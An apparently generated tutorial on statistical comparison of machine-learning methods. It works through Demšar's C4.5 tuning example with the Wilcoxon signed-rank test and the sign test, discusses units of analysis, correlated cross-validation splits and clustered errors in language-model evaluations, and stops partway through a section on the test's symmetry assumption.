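# Comparing machine-learning methods with the Wilcoxon test, Cliff's delta and Holm's procedure

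## What a significance test of two methods asks

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a new method by running it and an older one on a collection of datasets and recording the scores in a score table, which has one row per dataset and one column per method. A score might be the share of test examples that a model labels correctly, its average error in predicting a price, or its training time. In most score tables, the new method does better on some datasets, worse on a few and slightly better overall. The reader has to decide whether it is a better method or only happened to do better on the datasets its developers picked.

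A significance test of two methods calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the methods did not differ. The usual choice for two methods scored on the same datasets is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between their scores by size. Many researchers add Cliff's delta, which measures how large the difference is, and Holm's procedure, which limits the false positives that accumulate when a paper tests many pairs of methods.

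### Fourteen pairs of scores

The running example comes from Demšar (2006), *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. It concerns C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input, and each branch ends in a "leaf" that gives the prediction. The setting m is the smallest number of training examples that a leaf may hold. A low m lets the tree grow branches that fit a handful of examples, and a high m forces it to make broader distinctions.

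Demšar compared two versions of C4.5 on 14 two-class datasets from the public UCI repository. One version set m to zero. The other tried nine values of m between 0 and 50 on the training data and kept the one with the highest AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

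| Dataset | C4.5, m = 0 | C4.5, tuned m | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 |
| breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 |
| cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 |
| ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 |
| iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 |
| liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 |
| lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 |
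| lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 |
| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 |
| rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 |
| voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 |
| wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 |

Tuning raised the AUC on ten datasets, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on two. The average AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.820, with lymphography and rheum accounting for about half of that rise.

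The table already shows that the tuned version scored higher on lymphography. The test helps us judge whether it would also tend to score higher on datasets that are not in the table. The test treats these 14 datasets as a sample of the problems on which someone might use C4.5, so the sample size is 14, however many examples each dataset contains. Demšar notes that the sample size in such comparisons can be as small as five and is usually well below 30. Each dataset here counts as one independent observation, or unit of analysis, but in many machine-learning experiments identifying the unit takes some care.

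### From the null hypothesis to a decision

A significance test weighs the evidence against a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. For the C4.5 table, the null hypothesis is that the two versions perform equally well, but each test needs a more exact wording. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of methods for making predictions from tables of data, states that under the Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis, the paired differences are symmetrically distributed around zero.

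The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A crude test that looks only at which version won shows where such a number comes from. Leave out the two ties, and 12 datasets remain. If tuning made no difference, each of them would be as likely to show a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Twelve tosses can fall in 4,096 equally likely ways. In 79 of them at least ten are gains, and in another 79 at least ten are losses, which would have been just as surprising. The p-value is 158 divided by 4,096, or about 0.039. (This is a form of the sign test; the Wilcoxon test also uses the sizes of the differences, through their ranks.)

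To turn the p-value into a decision, a researcher compares it with a significance level, α, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α. The C4.5 result is "statistically significant" at the customary α of 0.05 but would not be at 0.01. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that researchers should fix α as part of the design, before they see any data, whereas they compute the p-value from the data. As Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Ronald Fisher used the p-value to gauge the evidence in a single experiment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson used α in a rule meant to keep the rate of mistakes low over a long run of experiments. Present-day practice combines the two approaches, which explains some of the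 confusion over what a p-value means.

A researcher can make two mistakes. A false rejection (Type I error) is concluding that tuning m helps when, across problems in general, it makes no difference. If the test's assumptions hold, α limits the risk of this to one in twenty. A missed difference (Type II error) is failing to reject the null hypothesis when tuning does help.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. It can be very low in small score tables. Suppose that tuning helps on 70% of all datasets and hurts on the other 30%. With 12 untied datasets, the win-counting test reaches significance at the 0.05 level only if one version wins at least ten times. This happens in about 25% of such experiments, so the test would usually miss a real and fairly consistent improvement. With 50 datasets, the power rises to about 78%.

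When power is low, the significant results also tend to overstate the effect. In the 12-dataset case, tuning has to win on at least ten datasets, or 83%, to reach significance, but its true win rate is 70%. Anyone who reads only the significant results will overestimate tuning. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate models, lists both low power and exaggerated estimates of detected effects as problems with small samples.

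### Which kind of test fits the table

Two samples are paired when each score in one has a partner in the other, as when both versions of C4.5 run on the same 14 datasets, and independent otherwise, as when one method runs on 14 datasets and the other on 14 different ones. In the table above, the AUC of untuned C4.5 ranges from 0.583 on lung cancer to 1.000 on mushroom, because some datasets are far harder than others. The average gain of 0.0155 is tiny compared with that spread. Subtracting within each row first removes the dataset's difficulty from the comparison. A t-test, which checks whether an average difference could be zero, gives a p-value of about 0.014 on these 14 paired differences. The t-test for independent samples, which ignores the pairing, gives about 0.80 on the same two columns.

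People usually choose a paired test because it has more power. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) examines how well software recovers web addresses from different file formats of the same publications, using 200 documents that each had a score under every format. The researchers chose the Wilcoxon test over one for independent samples, reasoning that pairing by document gives substantially more power.

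A parametric test assumes that the data follow a particular distribution, usually the bell-shaped normal curve. The paired t-test is parametric because, with few datasets, it relies on the differences in AUC being normally distributed. A nonparametric test drops that assumption, generally by replacing the values with ranks or signs, as the coin-toss calculation did when it ignored how much each version won by. In the C4.5 table, most differences lie between −0.01 and +0.025, but one is +0.063. That does not look much like a bell curve, though 14 values are too few to tell. Demšar notes the irony that the t-test depends on normality when samples are small, which is also when tests of normality have little power to detect departures from it.

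Nonparametric methods still make assumptions. Greenland and colleagues point out that they depend on random sampling or randomization. Fourteen datasets that happened to be in a public repository are not a random sample of any particular population, and using the Wilcoxon test instead of the t-test does not fix that.

An effect size measures how large a difference is, which a p-value cannot do because it also depends on the number of units. For the C4.5 table, the average AUC gain of 0.0155 and the median gain of 0.008 are both effect sizes. A difference can be statistically significant but negligible in size. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports an example from models trained on data in which one class is rare. Adjusting a model's predicted probabilities to make them more accurate lowered its AUC by a statistically significant amount, over as many as 100 matched pairs per comparison,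 but the loss was negligible by Cliff's delta.

### What a p-value does not give

The p-value of 0.039 does not mean that there is a 3.9% chance that tuning makes no difference. This is the first of the 25 misinterpretations that Greenland and colleagues list. The calculation assumed that the null hypothesis was true and measured how surprising the table would then be, so its result cannot also be the probability that the hypothesis is true. For the same reason, 0.039 is not the probability that chance alone produced the ten wins.

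An invented example shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. Suppose that a laboratory tries 100 changes to a learning program, of which ten help and 90 do nothing. It tests each one at a significance level of 0.05 with a power of 25%, as in the 12-dataset case. On average, it will get 4.5 false rejections from the useless changes and 2.5 correct ones from the useful changes. About 64% of its significant improvements are then false, although it ran every test properly. If the power were 90%, the share would fall to a third. To calculate the probability of a hypothesis from a p-value, one also needs to know how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand and how powerful the test was.

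Even highly trained people misinterpret significant results. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In a 1995 survey by Falk and Greenbaum, psychology students saw four wrong interpretations of a significant result and the option that none was correct, which only 13.2% chose. In a later study, 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. The exact rates deserve some caution because the studies differed widely and the reviewers judged some of their questions unclear or mistaken, but the misunderstanding appeared in many groups.

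A large p-value is just as easy to misread. If tuning had won on nine of the 12 untied datasets, the p-value would have been about 0.15. That would not show that the two versions perform equally well, and the best estimate of the win rate would still be 75%. *HTNN-MSC* (2026) introduces a method for grouping unlabelled data and compares it with nine others on 23 datasets. The method's accuracy differed significantly from that of seven of them. For the other two, the p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.0831, so the experiment did not detect a difference, but there may still be one.

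Finally, a p-value may be small because some assumption other than the null hypothesis is false. Greenland and colleagues argue that it tests all the assumptions behind the calculation, including that nobody chose the analysis for its result. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of research on a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class, describes a common violation of this last assumption. Researchers choose a method's settings on some parts of the data and then run the significance test on scores from those same parts. The new method's advantage comes partly from that selection, and the test doesn't correct for it.

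### How the standard recipe arose

By the early 2000s, statisticians and computer scientists had developed several tests for comparing two learning methods on a single dataset, but there was no agreed procedure for comparisons across many datasets. Demšar reviewed the papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings, from 1999 to 2003 and found 174 that compared at least two methods by some score. Depending on the year, between a quarter and a half of them used some statistical procedure to compare the methods overall.

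Pairwise t-tests were "about the only method" that these papers used to assess significance. Some tested two methods, some tested one method against each of the others, and some tested every method against every other. Demšar's example of the last practice is a paper that compares seven methods by running all 21 possible t-tests and then lists the pairs that differ. If the seven methods were in fact equally good, about one of those 21 tests would still come out significant on average. Corrections for this problem existed, but only a few ICML papers a year applied one. (The figures are approximate, since some papers did not describe their tests clearly.)

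Other papers counted wins and losses, and some counted only the wins that were significant on the individual dataset, on the grounds that the rest might be random. Demšar objects that if method A beat method B on each of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin, chance could explain any one of the wins but hardly all of them.

Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods over several datasets, and the Friedman test for comparing more than two. The Friedman test uses the methods' ranks on each dataset to test whether they differ at all, and further tests then identify which ones do. Demšar supported these recommendations with theory, since neither test needs normally distributed scores, and with an experiment. In repeated draws of ten datasets from a pool of 40, the Wilcoxon test detected differences more often than the t-test did.

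Twenty years later this approach is still in use, usually with Wilcoxon tests and Holm's procedure after the Friedman test. *Beyond IID* calls it "standard practice" and reports a Friedman test on 27 versions of 11 models over 142 datasets, then Wilcoxon tests on all 351 pairs, of which 260 remained significant after Holm's correction. The HTNN-MSC comparison follows the same order on a smaller scale. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2026) skips the Friedman test and uses paired Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction.

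Adoption is still uneven. Among the 71 studies in the SMOTE survey, the share without any significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021, and the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests were the most common choices. However, 19 of the 71 ran only uncorrected pairwise tests, while comparing their proposed method with a median of six competitors. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. About 45% used any formal statistical inference.

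## Which results count as independent pairs

The Wilcoxon test, the sign test and the paired t-test all treat each paired difference as separate evidence, so apart from the overall tendency, the difference on one row must give no information about the difference on another. The two scores within a pair may resemble each other, as they do in the C4.5 table.

If the 14 rows of the C4.5 table were each copied ten times, tuning would win on 100 rows and lose on 20. The p-value from the win-counting test would fall from 0.039 to below one in a billion, although nobody had run a new experiment. Many researchers do a milder version of this, called pseudoreplication, when they run two methods repeatedly on one dataset and enter every run as a new row.

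A formula shows how much it matters. Take n paired differences, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is

σ²/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If n differences each have variance σ² and every pair of them has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. If ρ is zero, this is σ²/n. Otherwise, for estimating the mean, the n differences are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. Ten differences with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, but a test that assumes independence treats them as ten. Adding more differences with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number above five.

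### What each unit stands for

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, lists four sources of random variation in comparisons of learning algorithms: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and wrong labels in the data. The unit of analysis determines which of these vary from pair to pair, and therefore how widely a conclusion applies.

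| Unit | What changes between units | What a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The whole problem | One method tends to do better on problems like these |
| Random seed | Chance events during training | One method does better when retrained on this training set and scored on this test set |
| Cross-validation fold or repeated split | The division of one dataset into training and test parts | One method does better on this problem, if the test allows for the overlap between divisions |
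| Test question | The question | One of these two trained models does better on questions of this kind |

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance events in a training run, such as a neural network's starting weights. Runs with different seeds on the same data are independent of one another, so ten seeds give ten valid observations, but only of performance on that data. If a network beats another method on all ten seeds, luck in training does not explain its lead on that dataset, though the lead may reverse on another dataset. Runs of two methods with the same seed form a pair only if the seed also fixes something both methods share, such as the data split. Otherwise, a test for independent samples is the right one.

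Pooling seeds across datasets overstates the number of independent pairs. Fourteen datasets with ten seeds each give 140 differences, but the ten from one dataset are all affected by whatever makes that dataset suit one method. If the correlation among those ten is 0.8, the 140 differences are equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

### Why folds and repeated splits overlap

When data are scarce, researchers use the same examples in turn for training and testing. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide a dataset into k equal parts, or folds, and test on each fold after training on all the others. Alternatively, they split the dataset at random into a training part and a test part, many times over. Both procedures produce paired differences that appear suitable for a t-test.

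In ten-fold cross-validation the test sets are separate, but any two training sets share eight folds, or 80% of the dataset. Random splits are worse because their test sets overlap too. Dietterich uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new example the label of the most similar training example, to show how the results become correlated. Suppose the data contain a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of another, and are split for two-fold cross-validation. If the whole small cluster lands in one fold, both runs have high error rates. If it divides evenly, both do well. Either way the two results are similar, so the spread between them is a poor measure of how far their average could be from the true error rate.

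Dietterich measured how often statistical tests wrongly reject the null hypothesis by applying them to comparisons in which it was true. The first experiment simulated two classifiers that had the same overall error rate but made most of their errors on different halves of the population of examples. In each of 1,000 trials, the simulation drew 300 examples and applied five tests at the 0.05 level.

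The resampled t-test, the most popular test at the time, ran a paired t-test on the differences from 30 random splits, and its false-alarm rate was far above 5%. Whenever the 300 examples happened to contain more from one half of the population, the imbalance affected every split, so adding splits made a chance difference look more significant. For classifiers that err 10% of the time, the design implies false alarms in about 11% of trials with 30 splits and about 24% with 100. Dietterich concluded that researchers should never use this test.

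That simulation left out the training step, so Dietterich ran a second experiment with C4.5 and a nearest-neighbour classifier on three classification problems. To measure false alarms, Dietterich weakened the better classifier until the two had the same average error rate. Of the four remaining tests, only the paired t-test on ten-fold cross-validation now had a false-alarm rate above the 5% target, at up to twice that level. It was also the most powerful, and Dietterich would still use it where missing a real difference is the worse mistake. On one problem, the other tests detected a gap of ten percentage points only about a third of the time. Dietterich called the conclusions tentative because they rested on two algorithms and three problems.

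As a replacement, Dietterich proposed the 5×2cv test, which repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. The two training sets in a repetition do not overlap. Each repetition i gives two differences, and their squared deviations from their own mean add up to a variance s²ᵢ. The test statistic is the first difference of the first repetition divided by the square root of the average of the five s²ᵢ, and it is compared with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Dietterich recommended this test for algorithms that can run ten times. For algorithms that can run only once, he recommended McNemar's test, which counts the test examples on which two classifiers disagree. According to Demšar, Bouckaert and Frank studied whether such tests give the same result when the experiment is repeated, found the 5×2cv test unsatisfactory and preferred a corrected form of the resampled t-test.

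The correction comes from Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. Suppose that a researcher makes J random splits with n₁ training examples and n₂ test examples each, and that S² is the sample variance of the J paired differences. The ordinary t-test estimates the variance of their average as S²/J. The corrected estimate is

(1/J + n₂/n₁) × S².

The extra term arises because the differences from different splits are correlated. Variation shared by all the splits does not appear in the spread between them, so S² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the true variance of the average difference by this quantity gives 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). The correlation ρ is unknown, but two random test sets share on average a fraction n₂/(n₁ + n₂) of their examples. If ρ equals that fraction, ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n₂/n₁. The correction is approximate because it assumes this value of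 ρ, and it can be too small for algorithms whose output changes a great deal with the training set.

With ten splits into 80% training and 20% test data, the multiplier rises from 0.1 to 0.35, so the standard error is 1.87 times as large. If ρ is 0.2, the uncorrected t-test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive about a quarter of the time. The term n₂/n₁ does not shrink as J grows, so more splits cannot make up for having only one dataset.

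### Averaging first and testing across datasets

A researcher with several datasets can avoid the problem by averaging the results from all folds, splits and seeds into one score per dataset and method, then testing one paired difference per dataset. Demšar argues that repeated splits then serve only to estimate each score, and that their overlap does not bias the estimate. The variance in the test comes from differences between separate datasets, so in this respect comparing methods over many datasets is simpler than comparing them on one. Demšar requires only that each score be reliable, and prefers that all methods run on the same random splits.

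Dietterich objected that sign tests and Wilcoxon tests across datasets ignore the uncertainty of each individual comparison. A dataset with 80 examples counts as much as one with 80,000, even though its score is far noisier. The tests do lose this information, but the noise also widens the spread of the paired differences, which the Wilcoxon test takes into account. Noisy scores therefore reduce power without adding false alarms, provided that the noise does not favour one method. More runs per dataset reduce the noise but not the differences between datasets.

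Schnurr and colleagues follow this order in their comparison of four ways to train networks that make predictions from tables. On one benchmark of 30 datasets, they ran five-fold cross-validation with four families of networks, which gave each training method 600 scores. They averaged over the folds and then over the families, which left 30 pairs for each Wilcoxon test. The test can support a claim about new datasets, but not about new families of networks, because averaging over the four families does not treat them as a sample.

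Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, state that the experimental unit is the dataset, not an individual prediction or seed. They tested whether five language models could classify the rows of a table without seeing any labelled examples. For each model, they averaged the AUC over up to five runs on each of 24 datasets, subtracted 0.5 (the AUC of random guessing) and ran a one-sided Wilcoxon test on the 24 differences, with Holm's correction across the five models.

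One scoring rule in their benchmark could undermine this design. It replaces any AUC below 0.5 with one minus that AUC, on the grounds that a reversed ranking is still informative. If the rule applies before the test, no difference from 0.5 can be negative, and even a model that guesses at random would appear to beat chance.

Novaes, de Paula Neto and Cardoso (2026), in *Fourier Analysis of Parametrized Interactive Quantum Classifiers*, instead used repeated splits of the same dataset as paired observations. They compared six variants of a classifier that simulates a small quantum system, on 11 datasets. They split each dataset at random into 80% training and 20% test data ten times, then ran a Friedman test and pairwise Wilcoxon tests separately for each dataset. In the Friedman tests, accuracy differed significantly among the variants on seven of the 11 datasets.

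The Wilcoxon test assumes that each of the ten differences is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, whatever the others are. Under that assumption, one of two equally good variants would win all ten comparisons in one experiment out of 512. If the differences are normally distributed with the correlation of 0.2 that Nadeau and Bengio's approximation implies, this happens in about one experiment out of 27, or about 19 times as often. Ten wins out of ten also gives the smallest p-value that ten pairs allow. Novaes and colleagues chose each variant's training settings by its average over the same ten test sets, which adds to the bias.

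Some of the larger gaps are surely real. On one synthetic problem, a variant reached an accuracy of 0.996 while the simpler ones stayed near chance. Better evidence would also have been easy to get. A program generated five of the 11 datasets by sampling at random from clusters with known settings, so drawing new data for each repetition would have given independent pairs on those five. Averaging each method's results on each dataset would have given 11 pairs for a test across problems.

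### Test questions and language models

Comparisons of language models usually involve two finished models answering the same questions. Since neither model is retrained, the question is the natural unit, and a significant result applies only to those two models on questions of that kind. McNemar's test suits these comparisons when each answer is either right or wrong. If one model alone is right on b questions and the other alone on c, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. Questions that both models answer correctly, or both miss, do not affect the statistic.

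Ignoring the pairing here makes real differences harder to find, which is the opposite of the effect of pseudoreplication. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, showed this with programs that identify grammatical relations, such as subject and object, in a shared test text. Let r be the correlation between two programs' results across the test items, and let s be the standard deviation of each program's score. The standard deviation of the difference between the scores is s√(2(1 − r)), but a test that assumes independence uses s√2.

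Two programs built on different principles had a median correlation of 0.38 across ten comparisons. In 40 comparisons between variants of a single program, every correlation was positive, and 37 were at least 0.50. A correlation of 0.38 makes the assumed standard deviation 1.27 times too large, and one of 0.80 makes it 2.24 times too large, so the observed gap between two programs would have to be larger by the same factor to reach significance.

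In one comparison, Yeh tested two programs on 103 relations of a single type. Both programs found 19 of them, the first alone found 28 and the second alone found six. McNemar's statistic is 21² / 34, or about 13, so the first program found significantly more. The second program had higher precision, the share of a program's answers that are correct, at 64% against 49%. A chi-squared test of this difference, which assumes that the programs' results are independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20. Yeh then used a randomization test. It randomly reassigned the answers that only one program gave between the two programs, about a million times, and counted how often the precision gap was at least as large as the real one. The p-value was below 0.04.

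Yeh left unsolved the problem that test items may depend on one another. Dependence doesn't change the average score, but it makes unusual results more likely, just as five coins that tend to land alike will more often all come up heads. Evaluations of language models contain many clusters of dependent items. A reading test may ask ten questions about each passage, and a multilingual test may contain the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several of its questions. If 1,000 questions come from 100 passages, and the paired differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 270 independent ones. The true standard error is then 1.9 times what a formula that assumes independence gives.

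As with datasets, the remedy is to average the differences within each passage first, which leaves 100 units for the test. Alternatively, a researcher can calculate a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the mean within each cluster before squaring them, so that deviations in the same direction increase the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language models and reports that on some popular evaluations the clustered standard error was more than three times the naive one.

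Repeated sampling creates clusters as well. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a researcher may put each question to a model several times, and ten answers to one question are not ten questions. The variance of the average score over n questions with K answers each is

(B + W/K) / n,

where B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. Suppose that a model scores 50% on 200 questions, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.10. With one answer per question the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, and with ten answers it is 2.8. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give 1.1. Extra answers help most when a model is unsure of many questions and hardly at all when it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on each one.

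### Whether the datasets are a sample of anything

Testing across datasets removes the overlap between training sets, but it still relies on the doubtful assumptions that the datasets are independent and that they are drawn from some population of problems.

Datasets in one collection can be related. In the C4.5 table, breast cancer, lymphography and primary tumor all came from the same oncology institute in Ljubljana. If a researcher averages their differences and counts them as one unit, tuning wins on 9 of 10 untied units instead of 10 of 12, and the p-value falls from 0.039 to about 0.021. Counting the three separately therefore doesn't exaggerate the significance here, but only because one of them was a loss, which the two wins outweigh in the average.

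Many of the 99 datasets in the collection of Grushina and colleagues are related. Of these, 24 are synthetic counterparts of the 24 real ones used in the Wilcoxon test, and 35 come from a single generator run with five seeds at each of seven levels of difficulty. Eight more mix text with ordinary columns, and each also appears in a text-only and a columns-only version. A test that treated all of these as separate rows would have far fewer independent units than its sample size suggests. Even the 24 real datasets fall into eight subject areas. Restricting a comparison to related problems is legitimate if the claim is equally narrow. Demšar gives the example of databases on one disease from several hospitals, where even a plain average of the scores makes sense.

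The other difficulty is how datasets are chosen for a benchmark. People pick them because they are public, clean and small enough to run, or because earlier papers used them, rather than drawing them at random from all problems. The p-value therefore has a firm meaning only for the datasets in the table. Like the p-value from Yeh's reshuffling, it is how often a gap this large would appear if someone swapped the methods' labels at random on each dataset. Extending the result to other problems requires a separate argument that they resemble the ones in the table.

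That argument can fail even between two respected benchmarks. Schnurr and colleagues compared DeltaNet, a network that reads a table row by row, with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. DeltaNet had the higher average AUC on their 30-dataset benchmark, 0.886 against 0.883, but CatBoost led on TabArena, 0.823 to 0.807. The researchers had trained DeltaNet on tables of at most 1,000 rows, and TabArena includes larger ones. A significant win on the first benchmark would therefore have been evidence only about small tables.

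A language model may also have seen a public dataset during training. Grushina and colleagues flagged two of their 24 established datasets as likely leaks. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, had an average AUC of 0.731 on the established datasets and 0.664 on eight published after October 2024. They attribute the drop to the newer datasets being harder, since a method that could not have memorized the older ones also did worse.

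Authors who choose their own datasets can tilt the result, on purpose or not. Of the 1,001 ways to pick four datasets from the C4.5 table, 14 put the untuned version ahead on average, including the selection of breast cancer, iris, lung cancer and mushroom. The share is small because there are only two methods and one wins fairly consistently. With many competing methods, there are more ways to tilt the result. Dehghani and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that the choice of tasks alone can significantly change which algorithm comes out ahead.

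Roque and colleagues (2025), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect for methods that predict future values of a series. Most studies in the field use four datasets. For 46% of the methods, some choice of four datasets put the method first, and for 77% some choice put it in the top three. Recent deep-learning methods were more sensitive to the choice than classical ones. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. A test run on the chosen four cannot detect such selection, because the p-value does not account for how the datasets were chosen.

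## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

With one paired difference per independent unit, the simplest test counts wins and losses. This ignores the sizes of the differences, which matter in the C4.5 table because tuning gained as much as 0.063 on a dataset and never lost more than 0.008. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, uses part of this information by ranking the differences by absolute size. According to *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026), Wilcoxon wanted to simplify calculation in the days before computers. The test's reputation as the safe choice for non-normal data came later, and Urbano thinks it is undeserved.

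### The algorithm, worked by hand

The test needs only the column of paired differences.

1. Subtract the first method's score from the second method's score on each of the N units.
2. Sort the differences by absolute size and number them from 1 (smallest) to N (largest). Differences of equal size share the average of the ranks they occupy.
3. Add up the ranks of the gains to get R⁺ and the ranks of the losses to get R⁻.
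4. Call the smaller of the two sums T.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if T is no larger than the critical value for N units, or convert T into a p-value.

Demšar ranks differences of exactly zero along with the others and splits their ranks evenly between the two sums, leaving out one zero if their number is odd. Most software drops zeros before ranking. The table shows both sets of ranks for the C4.5 data.

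| Dataset | Paired difference | Rank, zeros kept | Rank, zeros dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 | – |
| mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 | – |
| adult (sample) | +0.005 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| iris | −0.005 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 | 3 |
| liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 | 4 |
| breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 | 5 |
| voting | +0.009 | 8 | 6 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | +0.017 | 9 | 7 |
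| wine | +0.021 | 10 | 8 |
| primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 | 9 |
| cmc | +0.033 | 12 | 10 |
| rheum | +0.047 | 13 | 11 |
| lymphography | +0.063 | 14 | 12 |

With the zeros kept, R⁻ is the sum of the losses' ranks, 7 and 3.5, plus 1.5 from the zeros, which gives 12. R⁺ is the sum of the remaining ranks, 93. As a check, the two sums must add up to N(N + 1)/2, here 105. For 14 units and a significance level of 0.05, the critical value is 21. Since 12 is below 21, Demšar rejects the null hypothesis.

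For more than about 25 units, researchers usually convert T into a z-score:

z = [T − N(N + 1)/4] / √[N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24].

A z below −1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. In the C4.5 table, z is (12 − 52.5)/15.9, or about −2.54.

With the zero differences dropped, N is 12, the rank sums are 71.5 and 6.5, the critical value is 13 and z is −2.55. The conclusion is the same because only two of the 14 differences are zero and both would have had the lowest ranks.

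Dropping zeros can make the evidence for the winning method stronger when that method does slightly worse, as the statistician John Pratt showed in 1959. His example has 13 differences: one zero, 11 gains between 2 and 17, and one loss of 18. Without the zero, the loss has rank 12 of 12, and the two-sided p-value is 0.034. If the zero becomes a tiny loss, the losses have ranks 1 and 13 of 13, and the p-value falls to 0.027. Pratt proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences and then leaving them out of both sums.

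### Where the p-value comes from

If the null hypothesis is true, each difference is as likely to be a gain as a loss of the same size. We can therefore keep the sizes and ranks, flip the signs in every possible way and count how often the result is at least as lopsided as the observed one. With N nonzero differences, there are 2ᴺ equally likely sign patterns. For three differences with ranks 1, 2 and 3, the ranks of the losses in the eight patterns add up to 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

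The signs of the 12 nonzero differences in the C4.5 table can form 4,096 patterns. The losses' ranks add up to 6.5 or less in 15 of them: one with no losses, six with one, seven with two and one with three. The gains' ranks add up to 6.5 or less in another 15, so the exact p-value is 30/4,096, or 0.0073. Counting wins alone gave 0.039, which is higher because two large losses count the same as the two small ones in the real table.

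The z-score uses a normal approximation to the same distribution. Under the null hypothesis, each rank i has a probability of one half of being among the losses, so it adds i/2 to the expected loss sum and i²/4 to its variance. Adding these over all N ranks gives the N(N + 1)/4 and N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24 in the formula. For the C4.5 table, the approximate p-value is 0.011 and the exact p-value is 0.0073, so the exact calculation is worth using when N is small.

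The most extreme results are the two patterns in which every sign is the same, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᴺ, which is 0.0625 for five units and 0.031 for six. A method that beats its rival on all five datasets therefore cannot reach two-sided significance at the 0.05 level, however large its margins. In Urbano's simulations with five units, under dozens of conditions, the Wilcoxon test almost never rejected the null hypothesis. A one-sided test counts only patterns favouring one named method, so it can reach 0.031 with five units, but the researcher must choose the direction before seeing the data. Correcting for several tests raises the minimum number of units further.

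### Symmetry, the median and the mean

The null hypothesis of symmetry around zero means that, for any size d, a gain of at least d is as probable as a loss of at least d. This holds when the two methods are interchangeable, because swapping their labels then reverses the sign of all the differences without changing their distribution.

Many descriptions of the test are less precise. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on Bayesian alternatives to these tests, gives the null hypothesis as a median difference of zero, and Urbano also calls the Wilcoxon test formally a test of the median. This is correct only if the distribution of differences is symmetric, in which case the median equals the mean and the test is a test of both. Without symmetry, it is generally not a test of the median or the mean.

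Suppose a new method improves accuracy by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points on seven datasets and loses 5, 6 and 7 points on three others. The mean difference is −1.52 points, which favours the old method, but the median is +0.25, which favours the new one. The gains have ranks 1 to 7, which sum to 28, and the losses have ranks 8 to 10, which sum to 27. Because the rank sums are nearly equal, the p-value is 1, even though the differences are clearly not symmetric and the methods are clearly not interchangeable.

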